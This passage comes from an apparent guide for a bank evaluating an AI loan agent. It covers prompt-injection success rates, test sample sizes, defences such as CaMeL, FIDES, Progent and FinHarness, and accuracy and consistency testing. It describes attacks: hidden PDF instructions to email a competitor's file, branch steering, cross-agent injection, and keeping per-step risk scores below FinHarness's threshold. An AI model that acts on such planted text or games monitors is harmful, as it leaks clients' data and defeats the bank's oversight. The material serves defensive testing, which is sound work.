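More recent figures come from system cards, the documents in which AI developers describe their tests of a new model. In OpenAI's August 2026 update to its results for GPT-5.6 Sol, direct attacks succeeded about 0.05% of the time and indirect ones 3.77%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the successor model resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, so 0.21% succeeded, about one-eighteenth of the rate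 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The attacks in these tests come from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses to train its models to resist injection. A model may resist an attacker it has trained against better than an unfamiliar one. The same card includes an outside test by Gray Swan, a company that specialises in such attacks. Gray Swan used 1,810 selected attacks on agents that write code, operate a computer or call tools. With 15 attempts at each scenario, at least one attack succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

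The 0.21% and 8.5% figures differ partly because the attacks differ and partly because one covers a single attempt and the other fifteen. Repeated attempts made a large difference in an older example from VentureBeat. A single attack through a graphical interface on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts.

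If each attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance of success, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once would have reached 95% after about 15 attempts and near certainty long before 200. The rate levelled off instead, which suggests that attacks succeeded quickly in some scenarios and kept failing in others, however often the attacker tried. A bank is therefore better off finding and repairing the weak scenarios than treating injection as a small random risk spread evenly over all its renewals.

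Anthropic's newer models also resist prompt injection better. Anthropic reported in a June 2026 system card that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's injection benchmark. According to Digital Applied (2026), an agency that reviewed the system card, attacks on Claude Fable 5 in coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8. The testers made 200 attempts at each scenario and adapted their attacks as they went.

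A bank can use these cards to narrow its choice of model, but they can't replace its own test. None of them covers the bank's PDF software, email tool or loan system, and LivePI's group-chat results showed how much can go wrong in such tools. Much of the published evidence also concerns coding, which has little in common with reading a furniture maker's accounts.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose the bank runs 107 attacks, as many as FinVault has vulnerabilities, and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero, since a rare failure may simply not have come up. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no success in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one at which that chance falls to 5%:

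(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 107, this gives p = 2.8%, so the bank can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 2.8%. Dividing 3 by n gives nearly the same answer and is easier to remember.

| Trials without a success | Highest rate compatible with the result, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 107 | 2.8% |
| 169 | 1.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

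LivePI's defended run had no successful attacks in 169 cases, which puts it in the third row at best. To show that the attack success rate is below 1%, a bank needs about 300 trials with no successful attacks, or about 470 with one.

Independence is the condition that testers break most easily. If the bank runs 30 PDFs ten times each, it has 300 runs. But if the agent does much the same thing each time it gets the same PDF, the bank learns little more than it would from 30 trials, and the limit is closer to 9.5%. Repeated runs show how much the model's behaviour varies on one attack, but testing how it copes with attacks in general requires new ones, with different wording, placement and goals. FinVault's 856 attacks also amount to fewer than 856 independent trials, because eight of them target each vulnerability.

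A total can also hide a weak channel. If the bank spreads its 300 clean trials evenly over five channels, each channel gets 60, and the limit for any one channel is about 4.9%. The bank needs 300 clean trials on emails alone to claim 1% for emails.

The calculation also assumes that the test attacks resemble real ones. Attackers who can adapt to a defence generally succeed more often than the attacks in a fixed set of tests. The limit of 1% therefore applies only to the kinds of attack the bank thought of, and the bank should add new kinds to its tests as they become known. OpenAI has retired two of its older injection tests because recent models pass them almost every time.

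### A pass mark the bank can defend

The bank should set a separate pass mark for each forbidden outcome. A single mark, such as "under 1%", would be simpler but hard to justify, because some outcomes do more harm than others. An email that sends a competitor's file outside the bank can't be recalled, but a memo that omits the auditor's doubts does no harm if the credit officer reads the accounts. The bank should set the marks before the test so that nobody can choose them to suit the results.

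For outcomes that the gateway can prevent, such as an email to an unknown address, the pass mark can be zero successful attacks in at least 300 varied attempts with all controls switched on. This is reasonable because the gateway applies fixed rules, so a single success means a rule is missing or faulty. The bank should also run the attacks in the sealed copy with the gateway's refusals switched off. If the agent then sends the file in a third of the runs, the bank depends heavily on the gateway and may want a different model or a narrower email tool.

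False statements in the memo are harder to handle because no gateway rule can recognise them. The acceptable rate depends on whether a later check would catch the error. If ordinary code recalculates the coverage ratio, the bank can tolerate some memos that misstate it. The limit should be stricter for memos that omit a doubt raised in the auditor's report, because only a careful reader would notice the omission. If the agent can't meet that limit, the bank can have an analyst read the report in every case.

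An estimate of expected losses can help the bank to rank outcomes, but it shouldn't be the only basis for setting the mark or accepting a known weakness, because the bank doesn't know how many borrowers will plant instructions. Suppose that five do so each year and that each success costs the bank $200,000. The expected loss is $28,000 a year at a success rate of 2.8% and $10,000 at 1%, so 200 more trials might look like a poor investment. But a method that works once may spread, and an attacker may try more than once. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 15 independent attempts has a 14% chance of succeeding at least once.

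The bank also needs a rule for what happens after a failure. If developers fix the fault and run the same 300 attacks again, a clean result mainly shows that they fixed those cases. If they change nothing important and retest with new attacks, the agent will eventually pass by luck. When the true success rate of attacks is 1%, an agent has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure, and about a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten tests. The bank should therefore withhold some attacks from the developers, use fresh ones after each fix, and record every run, including those that failed.

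Every limit on successful attacks needs a matching limit on false alarms, or developers can meet the first by making the agent useless. The bank might accept interruptions to 1% of legitimate tool calls, roughly LivePI's figure, as long as the affected renewals still finish the same day. It should measure both rates on the same version of the system so that a team can't report the attack rate with a strict filter and the false alarm rate with a loose one.

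A retest should allow for chance. If three of 300 attacks led the agent to attempt an email in March and six do in June, the difference could easily be chance, and the bank should run more trials before attributing it to the new model version. But one completed theft of a client's file in June is enough to stop the release, whatever the March figure was.

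## Checking tool calls in context

The loan agent's tool gateway can check that an email goes to the address on file, but it can't detect whether text planted in a PDF influenced the email's content. It also lets the agent propose a $2 million limit once the coverage calculation has run, regardless of how the agent arrived at that figure. To catch harmful calls that pass these checks, the bank has to consider where the values in a call came from or what the agent did beforehand.

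Researchers have built some controls that restrict what outside text can influence, and others that score the risk of each step and have a second model judge the tool call.

### Fixing the plan before reading

The loan agent normally chooses each step after reading the results of the last one, so a sentence in a PDF can change what it does next. In a plan-first design, a model makes those choices before any outside text arrives. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, does this by dividing the work between a model that plans and a model that reads, an idea Willison had proposed in 2023. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes how the parts fit together. In the furniture maker's renewal they would work as follows:

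1. The planning model receives the analyst's request and the list of tools, but no documents. It writes a short program: fetch the accounts, extract the income and debt payments, query the repayment history, calculate coverage, draft the memo, email the address on file if papers are missing, and propose a limit.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the program line by line, fetches the PDF and keeps it away from the planning model.
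3. The reading model, which has no tools, receives the PDF and a narrow question, such as what the net operating income is.
4. The interpreter stores the answer under a name, with a tag that records where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags on the values with the bank's rules, and allows or refuses the call.

Suppose the PDF contains a hidden instruction to fetch a competitor's file and email it. The reading model may try to follow it, but it can only return an answer, and the program has no line that fetches another client's file. The wording of the attack can't change the program because the planning model never receives it.

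*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with five models in systems where one agent hands work to several helpers. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL on every agent. Most of the gain came from older models. GPT-4.1's attack success rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%, while Claude Fable 5's was only 1.5% without CaMeL and GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without it. The attacks were a fixed set, and the paper notes that attackers who adapt have succeeded against every leading model in a large public test. For a current model, CaMeL is therefore mainly useful against attacks that this test didn't include.

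Every attack that still succeeded crossed from one agent to another. In one, the main agent copied text from a web page into its instructions to a messaging helper, which treated the whole message as trusted. A loan agent could make the same mistake by telling an email helper to "send the borrower this summary" and pasting in text from the PDF. No attack succeeded against Peters-Gill and colleagues' revised version, multi-CaMeL. It sends instructions and outside text through separate channels, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

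The drawback is that the agent cannot easily change its plan. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average. Most failures occurred because the agent had to read something before it could tell that another step was needed. In a loan renewal, the auditor's note might refer to a separate schedule of leases that the program never fetches. Some helpers also failed to find the requested data and returned data for a nearby date or machine instead, and the program continued. A loan program could similarly calculate this year's coverage from last year's accounts, even without an attack.

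The planning model can prepare for surprises by writing branches, such as "if a tax return is missing, request it". This becomes laborious when many things can vary. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planning model's programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four for the simpler tasks in AgentDojo. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models working without CaMeL's restrictions.

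Attackers can also exploit the program's branches. In an attack that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering, false information sends the program down a path that its planner wrote for another purpose. In their example, an advertisement is disguised as a cookie notice. The program has a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicks on the advertisement and lands on the attacker's site. Similarly, if the loan program skips the request for tax returns whenever the accounts are audited, a false audit statement in the PDF would make it skip the request.

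### Labelling data by origin

An agent can keep more freedom if the software tracks outside text as it moves through the task. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present FIDES, a Microsoft design in which every value carries two labels. One records whether the value is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. A value made from several others takes the stricter label in each respect. If any ingredient is untrusted, so is the result, and only people who may read all the ingredients may read it:

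readers(x and y together) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

For example, both the bank's staff and the borrower may read the repayment history, but only staff may read the internal risk grade. A sentence based on both the history and the grade is for staff only, so the software blocks the agent from emailing it to the borrower. The access token cannot provide this protection because it gives the agent access to the borrower's whole file.

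If the planning model read the PDF, everything it wrote afterwards would count as untrusted and the rules would block most of its work, so FIDES shows it only a name for the hidden text. The planning model can pass that name to a tool, or ask a second model, which has no tools, a question about the text. FIDES hides the answer too, but the rules can let the planning model see a yes or no, or a choice from a short list, because such answers leave almost no room for an instruction. The loan agent could ask whether the accounts mention a separate schedule of leases, and fetch the schedule if they do.

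The bank's main rule might be that the agent may use text from a PDF to fill in the memo but not to choose an email's recipient. Costa and colleagues give a similar rule for messages, which requires only the recipient, not the text, to come from a trusted source.

| Value | Origin | May it go in the memo? | May it choose an email's recipient? | May it go in an email to the borrower? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
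| Address on file | Loan system, after a phone check | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Accountant's new address" | PDF | Yes | No | Only after the analyst approves the text |
| Net operating income | PDF | Yes | No | Only after the analyst approves the text |
| Internal risk grade | Loan system | Yes | No | No |

The proposed credit limit is harder to handle. It depends on coverage, which depends on an income figure from the PDF, so a rule that allowed only trusted values to affect a proposal would block every renewal. The bank could make an exception for numbers, which can't contain an instruction to fetch someone's file but can still be false.

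Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its rules switched off, and none with the rules on. Hiding untrusted text did not stop every attack on its own, because the planning model could still reveal it. The team had labelled every field used in the benchmark's attacks as untrusted, so the test measured how well the rules work when the labels are right. A bank would have to label its fields without knowing which ones an attacker will use.

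The rules lowered the completion rate on banking tasks, from 98.8% for the ordinary agent to 52.5% for FIDES. An ordinary agent with the same rules but no hidden text completed 37.5%. Many of the banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules prevent.

### Narrowing permissions during a task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the gateway's rules as the task proceeds, without changing how the agent works. A model reads the user's request and writes rules about which tools the agent may call and with what values. After a tool call, the model may suggest changes to these rules. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then determines whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones did not. If they would, the change needs approval. Otherwise it takes effect at once.

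In the loan example, the first rules might allow emails to the borrower without specifying an address. When the loan system returns the address on file, the rules are automatically narrowed to allow only that address. If the PDF then leads the model to add the "accountant's new address" to the rules, the solver detects the wider permission and the gateway holds the change for the analyst.

In AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent lowered the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent lost little function on either. In these tests, Shi and colleagues approved every request for wider permissions, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of rule changes needed approval, but if each of the loan agent's 25 calls led to a change, the bank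 would still face 600 approvals a month. It could avoid most of them by writing the rules once, since every renewal is much the same task.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's protection depends on correct rules and covers only tool calls, so it does not stop an attack that changes the text of an answer. It also warns that hostile tool results may lead the model to loosen the rules. The approval step guards against this only if the approver notices the problem.

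Progent did much worse when the right action depended on what the agent read. With GPT-4o-mini, it completed fewer than 30% of the legitimate tasks in a benchmark that Wang and colleagues built to test this. They also judged 34 of the 41 defences they surveyed unable to handle such tasks. A loan agent that must apply the terms of each borrower's agreement has many tasks of this kind.

### Scoring risk as the agent works

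FinHarness, a system for financial agents from May 2026, allows the agent to read outside text and watches for signs of trouble. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FINHARNESS*, begin by scoring the user's request with fixed rules:

request score = max(0.4 × action + 0.3 × amount + 0.3 × product, pressure, injection)

The action value ranges from 0 to 0.80, depending on whether the user wants to read something, change it or override a control. An amount above 100,000 yuan or a risky product counts as 0.40. Signs of pressure on the agent, or phrases typical of prompt injection, count as 0.85 and can determine the whole score on their own. The software also compares each message with earlier ones. For example, a reference to an approval that never happened keeps the score high for the rest of the session, while weaker signs count for less with each new message.

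The tool call's score is the highest of its scores on five warning signs: a powerful tool, a dangerous parameter, an unusual value, a discrepancy in what the agent has read, and a call out of order, such as making a change before any verification. The step's risk is the higher of the tool score and the request score.

A model judge then assesses the proposed call before it runs, using the request, the warning signs and at most two earlier steps. The judge is normally GPT-4o-mini, but GPT-4o takes over if the last five risk scores add up to more than 1.0. A verdict of "unsafe" blocks the call. If the verdict is "uncertain", the call can go ahead, but the software adds the warning signs to the agent's input so the agent can refuse, change its plan or refer the matter to a person.

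In Jia and colleagues' example, a company seeks approval for a 20 million yuan invoice for "technical consulting services", which is a sign of a fake trade. Each of the five steps scores only 0.22:

| Step | Risk of this step | Total of the last five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 1.10 |

The weaker judge checked each step separately and let the attack through. With FinHarness, the total passed 1.0 at the fifth step, and the agent received the accumulated evidence and then referred the case to a person.

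The total alone is a poor sign of an attack, though. A plain request to change a record, with an action value of 0.55 and no other warning sign, scores 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.22. That score is added again at each step until the user's next message, so five harmless steps would also reach 1.10. In the tests, the stronger judge handled 20.3% of the steps in legitimate cases and 19.8% of those in attacks. The total only determines which judge examines the call, and that judge still has to decide whether it is part of an attack.

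### What FinHarness achieved

Jia and colleagues tested FinHarness on 107 attacks and 107 legitimate requests from FinVault, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. They compared FinHarness with other safeguards, including GuardAgent and InferAct, two earlier systems in which a model checks an agent's actions. They had to adapt both for these tests.

| Safeguard | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate requests approved |
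|---|---|---|
| Compliance instructions only | 38.3% (41) | 41.1% (44) |
| Stronger judge at every step, without FinHarness | 17.8% (19) | 36.4% (39) |
| FinHarness | 15.0% (16) | 39.3% (42) |
| FinHarness with the stronger judge at every step | 8.4% (9) | 37.4% (40) |
| GuardAgent, adapted | 2.8% (3) | 8.4% (9) |
| InferAct, adapted | 0.9% (1) | 8.4% (9) |

FinHarness stopped more than half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The tested agent approved 44 of the 107 legitimate requests without it and 42 with it. At those rates, the loan agent would complete about 164 of its 400 monthly renewals without FinHarness and 157 with it, so analysts would have to handle most renewals either way. With GuardAgent or InferAct, it would complete only about 34, so their low attack figures are of little use to a bank.

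Each case counts for almost one percentage point, and the team ran each only once, so the three-attack difference between FinHarness and the stronger judge alone could easily be chance. FinHarness's clearer advantage is its lower cost, since it called the stronger judge 138 times, compared with 646 when that judge checked every step. The models are also old, and a current agent might approve far more legitimate requests and resist more attacks unaided, so a bank can't expect the same percentages from its own system.

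The benefit was smaller on FinVault's full set of 856 attacks, where 20.1% succeeded against FinHarness and 24.1% against the weaker judge alone. FinHarness did much better than the weaker judge alone on forged documents, cutting the rate from 32.1% to 7.1%. It did worse on direct injection, where six of 24 attacks succeeded instead of two. In one of the six, the attacker asked the agent to change an amount in an audit record, claiming that this would correct a data entry error. The total rose above 1.0 and the stronger judge took over, but it accepted the explanation.

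The judge also has to act before the tool runs. When the stronger judge checked every step, 17.8% of attacks succeeded if it checked beforehand and 38.3% if it checked afterwards, which was the same rate as with no judge.

Jia and colleagues did not test attackers who know how FinHarness works. Such an attacker could try to keep every step at 0.20, because five such steps add up to exactly 1.00, which never brings in the stronger judge.

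### Choosing between the approaches

| | Fixed plans and origin labels | Narrowing permissions | Risk scores with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Planted text cannot add actions or reach a forbidden value, if the labels and software are correct | The agent gains no new permission without approval | None |
| Lost function | Large when a document should determine the next step | Small on simple tasks, large when a document matters | Small in FinVault, from a low start |
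| Delay | Extra calls to the reading model | Rule updates and some approvals | One judge call for each tool call |
| Cost to set up | High: the bank must describe each tool's output or label its data | Moderate: a check between agent and tools | Moderate: scores and thresholds to tune |

Extra models can slow an agent considerably. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Task Shield, a defence that checks each action against the user's task, took 311% of the normal time, and another defence, MELON, took 192%. Progent took 79%, but only because it refused many tasks early. Under FinHarness, the loan agent would need 10,000 judge calls a month, about 2,000 of them to the stronger model if the proportion in the tests held. A delay of several minutes would hardly matter for a credit line that expires in sixty days, but it would be unacceptable for card payments.

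Cleaning the text before the agent reads it takes fewer resources. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model trained to remove planted instructions while keeping the commands that belong in a document. The model also reads the user's request, which gives it some basis for keeping a covenant but deleting an order to the agent. Across several benchmarks, attack success fell from over 40% to about 2%, while usefulness fell by only about 1%. However, the developers accept that the most sophisticated attacks may defeat the filter.

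For the loan agent, origin labels make most sense on emails, because the agent rarely has a good reason to take a recipient from a PDF. Fixing every step of the renewal in advance would probably be too rigid, because the accounts and agreements vary so much. Risk scores could help with calls that pass the label checks, such as a call that proposes a limit after several odd requests from the same analyst.

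### False facts in a genuine-looking document

Suppose the furniture maker forges its accounts to show an operating income of $500,000 instead of $420,000, which raises its coverage above the required 1.20. The PDF contains no instruction, so a fixed plan runs as intended. The income figure has the right label, and the bank has to let it reach the memo.

Wang and colleagues found that Progent and MELON did little to stop attacks that changed a value the agent needed or invented a fact on which its decision depended. Shi and colleagues left two such attacks, which use false information to steer a traveller to a different hotel, out of their AgentDojo tests. They argued that someone who controls the information doesn't need prompt injection, and that a person could not spot the deception either.

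FinHarness's results on forged documents suggest that a judge can catch some forgeries, perhaps because their details conflict with other records. If the furniture maker also changes the profit, tax and cash figures to match its false income, the judge may find no conflict. Only evidence outside the borrower's control, such as payments through its account at the bank, could then expose the forgery.

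## Testing accuracy and consistency

The loan agent will sometimes take a figure from the wrong column, even with honest borrowers and no planted instructions. The bank can measure how often this happens by running the agent on finished renewals and comparing its memos with answers that experts have agreed on.

### Choosing the cases

The bank draws 200 files at random from last year's 4,800 renewals. If staff picked the files, they would probably favour tidy ones, and the test result would not apply to the rest.

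A random sample contains few rare cases. If one borrower in a hundred has changed its financial year-end, a sample of 200 files will include about two such borrowers, with a 13% chance of including none. The bank therefore adds a second set of, say, 60 difficult files, with scanned accounts, restated figures, guarantees from a parent company or missing tax returns. It should report the results for the two sets separately, because pooling them would make difficult files 23% of the test and overstate the error rate in ordinary work.

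Each file must look as it did when the analyst first opened it. The agent must not have access to the signed memo for that renewal, or a document search could return the answer.

The signed memo is also an unreliable answer key, since the analyst may have misread the accounts as well. Two experienced analysts should work out the answers independently, and a third should settle any disagreement. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, found that even easy questions need this much checking. Four people attempted each of 315 draft questions that the team considered simple, and only 80.3% of their answers were right. The team dropped the questions that fewer than three of the four solved. An audit then removed 115 of the remaining 251 for faults such as ambiguous wording or a wrong reference answer.

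Sometimes the experts find that a file supports two answers, for example because the credit policy is unclear about whether a one-off grant counts as operating income. The bank should then clarify the policy or accept both answers.

### Scoring the errors

The bank scores each field and decision in the memo separately, including income, debt payments, coverage, the covenant result, the auditor's doubts and the proposed limit, so that developers can see what to fix. They also need to know what kind of error the agent made.

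| Kind of error | In the furniture maker's memo | How the grader finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong figure | Income of $500,000, from last year's column | The figure differs from the answer key |
| Omission | No mention of the auditor's doubts | An item in the key is missing from the memo |
| Invented fact | A bankruptcy that never happened | A statement in the memo has no basis in the file |
| Wrong inference | Coverage of 1.05 "meets" a covenant of 1.20 | The facts are right but the conclusion is wrong |
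| Failure to say "unknown" | A tax figure, although the return is missing | The key says "unknown" and the memo gives a value |

Checking only the memo's statements will miss omissions, so the grader also has to check that each item in the answer key appears in the memo. One misread income figure also causes errors in the coverage ratio, the covenant result and perhaps the limit. The grader should record these as one error and its consequences, and recalculate coverage from the agent's own income figure to check the arithmetic.

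Errors also differ in cost. Suppose the bank tests two versions of the agent and gives each kind of error a number of points:

| Error | Points for each | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong date or name | 1 | 14 | 2 |
| Wrong income, covenant result unaffected | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Auditor's doubts omitted | 20 | 1 | 3 |
| Wrong income, covenant result reversed | 30 | 2 | 3 |
| **Number of errors** | | **21** | **11** |
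| **Total points** | | **102** | **158** |

Version B makes about half as many errors but does more damage. With counts this small, the difference could be due to chance, so the bank should test more files before it chooses. The points are a matter of judgement and should cover harm to borrowers as well as to the bank.

### Six wrong income figures in 200 files

Version A got the income figure wrong in 6 of the 200 random files, or 3%. At 400 renewals a month, that is about 12 memos a month. The true rate could be higher or lower, because another 200 files would have given a slightly different count. A common formula for the range, the Wilson interval, uses the observed rate p, the number of files n, and z, which is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

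(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 6 errors in 200 files, the interval runs from 1.4% to 6.4%, or about 6 to 26 memos a month. Only two of the six errors, or 1% of the files, reversed the covenant result. The interval for these is 0.3% to 3.6%, or 1 to 14 memos a month. The bank's estimate is least precise for its most expensive errors because they are the rarest.

The average error rate can also hide a concentration of errors in one group of files. Suppose 10 of the 200 files came from accounting software that prints last year's figures first, and five of the six errors were in those files. The error rate would then be 50% for those borrowers and about 0.5% for everyone else. If analysts entered the income by hand for that group, the expected number of wrong figures would fall from 12 a month to about two.

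### What current models get wrong in financial work

Most earlier finance tests required a fact or a calculation from a document. *DeepFinance* (Sonwalkar, 2026) argues that real deals also require people to choose between conflicting sources, make sound assumptions and leave a record that others can audit. It sets 21 tasks from private equity and investment banking, with an average of 19 files and 84 marking criteria per task. A professional needs about 27 hours to complete one.

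商傳媒's *頂尖 AI 實測投行初階工作 合格率僅一成難以替代人力* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a similar test by Handshake AI, which evaluates AI models. Agents did a junior banker's work using email, chat, calendar and file storage. The test included more than 1,300 simulated emails. The testers sometimes corrected the data late in a task to see whether the agent would adjust.

Two other tests use shorter tasks. Vals AI's *Finance Agent* covers a financial analyst's core research work. GDP.pdf tests reasoning over 100 long professional documents in ten fields, with evidence spread across text, tables, charts and footnotes. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, gives a model credit for a GDP.pdf task only if its answer meets every criterion.

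| Test | What the score counts | Leading model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent, version 2.1 | Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.2 | 69.47% |
| DeepFinance | Criteria met | GPT-6 Astra | 57.6% |
| GDP.pdf | Tasks with every criterion met | Gemini 4 Neon, level with the best | 33.4% |
| Handshake AI's test | Tasks passed | Claude Opus 5 | About 11% |

The scores vary so much partly because the tests are marked differently. In Handshake AI's test, the top three models averaged about 70% when they got credit for partly finished work. GDP.pdf has almost 13 criteria per task, so a model that met each one 92% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all of them and pass on only about a third of the tasks. The bank should therefore report both the share of correct fields and the share of memos without a serious error.

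More computing effort does not always help. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Neon scored 33.4% on GDP.pdf at a high reasoning setting and 28.0% at a higher one. GDP.pdf has only 100 documents, so the gap may be chance, but the bank should test the setting it plans to use.

A loan renewal is much shorter than a 27-hour deal, so these scores don't predict the loan agent's results well. The kinds of error are more informative. Sonwalkar found that leading models often calculate correctly from the wrong inputs, as happens when the loan agent uses last year's income. The models also find evidence relevant to the decision but then fail to act on it. Handshake AI's agents made small, humanlike mistakes, such as citing the wrong data or forgetting an attachment.

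### Saying "unknown"

To test whether the agent reports missing information, the bank can remove one document from each of 40 complete files. If the tax return is missing, the agent should answer that the file does not show the taxable income. The bank should also test the agent on the complete files, because an agent that answers "unknown" when the file contains the answer creates work for analysts.

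The marking scheme matters here. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that tests which reward right answers without penalising wrong ones encourage models, and the laboratories that train them, to attempt every question. Suppose a right answer earns one point, "unknown" earns nothing and a wrong answer costs c points. A guess then gains points on average only if its chance of being right is above

c / (1 + c)

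When a test gives one point for a right answer and zero for no answer, any guess is worthwhile unless wrong answers are penalized. Deducting nine points for a wrong answer makes a guess worthwhile only if it is more than 90% likely to be right, which is closer to what a lender needs.

Artificial Analysis also measures how often models guess at factual questions they cannot answer correctly. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines this "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by the total of wrong, partial and unattempted answers. The November figures below come from the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the October figures from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

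| Model | Month in 2026 | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 4% |

The rate excludes correct answers, so 59% does not mean that most of a model's answers are false. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 11% of the remaining 42%, or about 5% of all questions. The questions also test what a model remembers, whereas the loan agent works from a file. A high rate is a reason to test thoroughly how the agent handles missing documents, but it does not predict the results.

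Developers' own figures can differ widely from these. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and, about three hours later, 2%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate. That month, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51% for the same model. The two tests clearly measure different things, so a bank cannot compare suppliers using published rates from different tests.

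### Getting it right every time

Running each file once does not show whether the agent would give the same answer again. Humanity's First Exam measures consistency with 544 questions, such as counting the mugs in a picture or following a simple rule, arranged in 136 groups of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times. From the results, Kelly and colleagues calculated how often a model would answer all four variants in a group correctly four times each, for a total of 16 correct answers.

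| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% on the stricter measure. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions it got right only some of the time.

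GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were mostly consistent across runs. It was right 97.8% of the time and got 16 answers in a row right 92.4% of the time. If its errors had been random, the second figure would have been only about 70%. It was higher because the errors were concentrated in a few questions that Astra almost always got wrong. Repeated runs of a loan memo would agree on such an error, so only checking them against an answer key would reveal it.

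Testing close variants reveals other weaknesses. When one of the twelve best models failed anywhere in a group of four variants, it usually failed on only one. The bank can create similar variants by swapping the columns in a set of accounts, renaming the borrower or moving a footnote, none of which should change the coverage ratio.

About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as a misjudged position or a miscount. Extra reasoning helped little with these errors. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its strict score by 42.4 percentage points on mathematical tasks and by 3.1 on visual ones. A bank that receives scanned accounts may therefore gain more from better table-extraction software than from a more expensive reasoning setting.

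Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so their rates do not apply to everyday work. Each question also has only one step, while a loan renewal has many.

### The same decision by a different route

An agent can also reach the same decision in different ways. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) examined 2,957 recorded runs on invented cases, in which agents either assessed suspicious transactions or handled faulty financial data by repairing it, quarantining it or passing it to a person. Claude Sonnet 4 handled each of 50 faulty-data cases three times. It made the same decision all three times in 84% of the cases, but called the same tools in the same order in only 26%.

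A difference in tool calls is sometimes harmless, as when an agent makes two independent lookups in the opposite order. In a case with a negative trade price, however, Sonnet chose quarantine three times but only once called the tool that alerts a person. A bank that compared only the decisions would have missed this. In three compliance cases, by contrast, another model used the same sequence of tools each time and reached different decisions.

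These models are now old, and the software may have inflated the agreement. When it could not read a decision, it recorded a default, and the logs do not show where. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) tested newer models with software that did not fill in missing decisions, and the results were similar. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 ran each case three times. On average, 94–95% of runs matched the most common decision for their case, but only 45–52% matched the most common sequence of tool calls when the comparison included the values passed to each tool. In one data case, Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order every time, but because of a small change in a search term, one run found no history while the other two found a record of 50 earlier cases.

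An agent can give the same wrong answer in every run, for example by always taking last year's income from the furniture maker's accounts. Two runs may also reach the right answer in different ways. The bank should therefore score accuracy and agreement between runs separately, and examine cases where runs reached the same decision but consulted different records.

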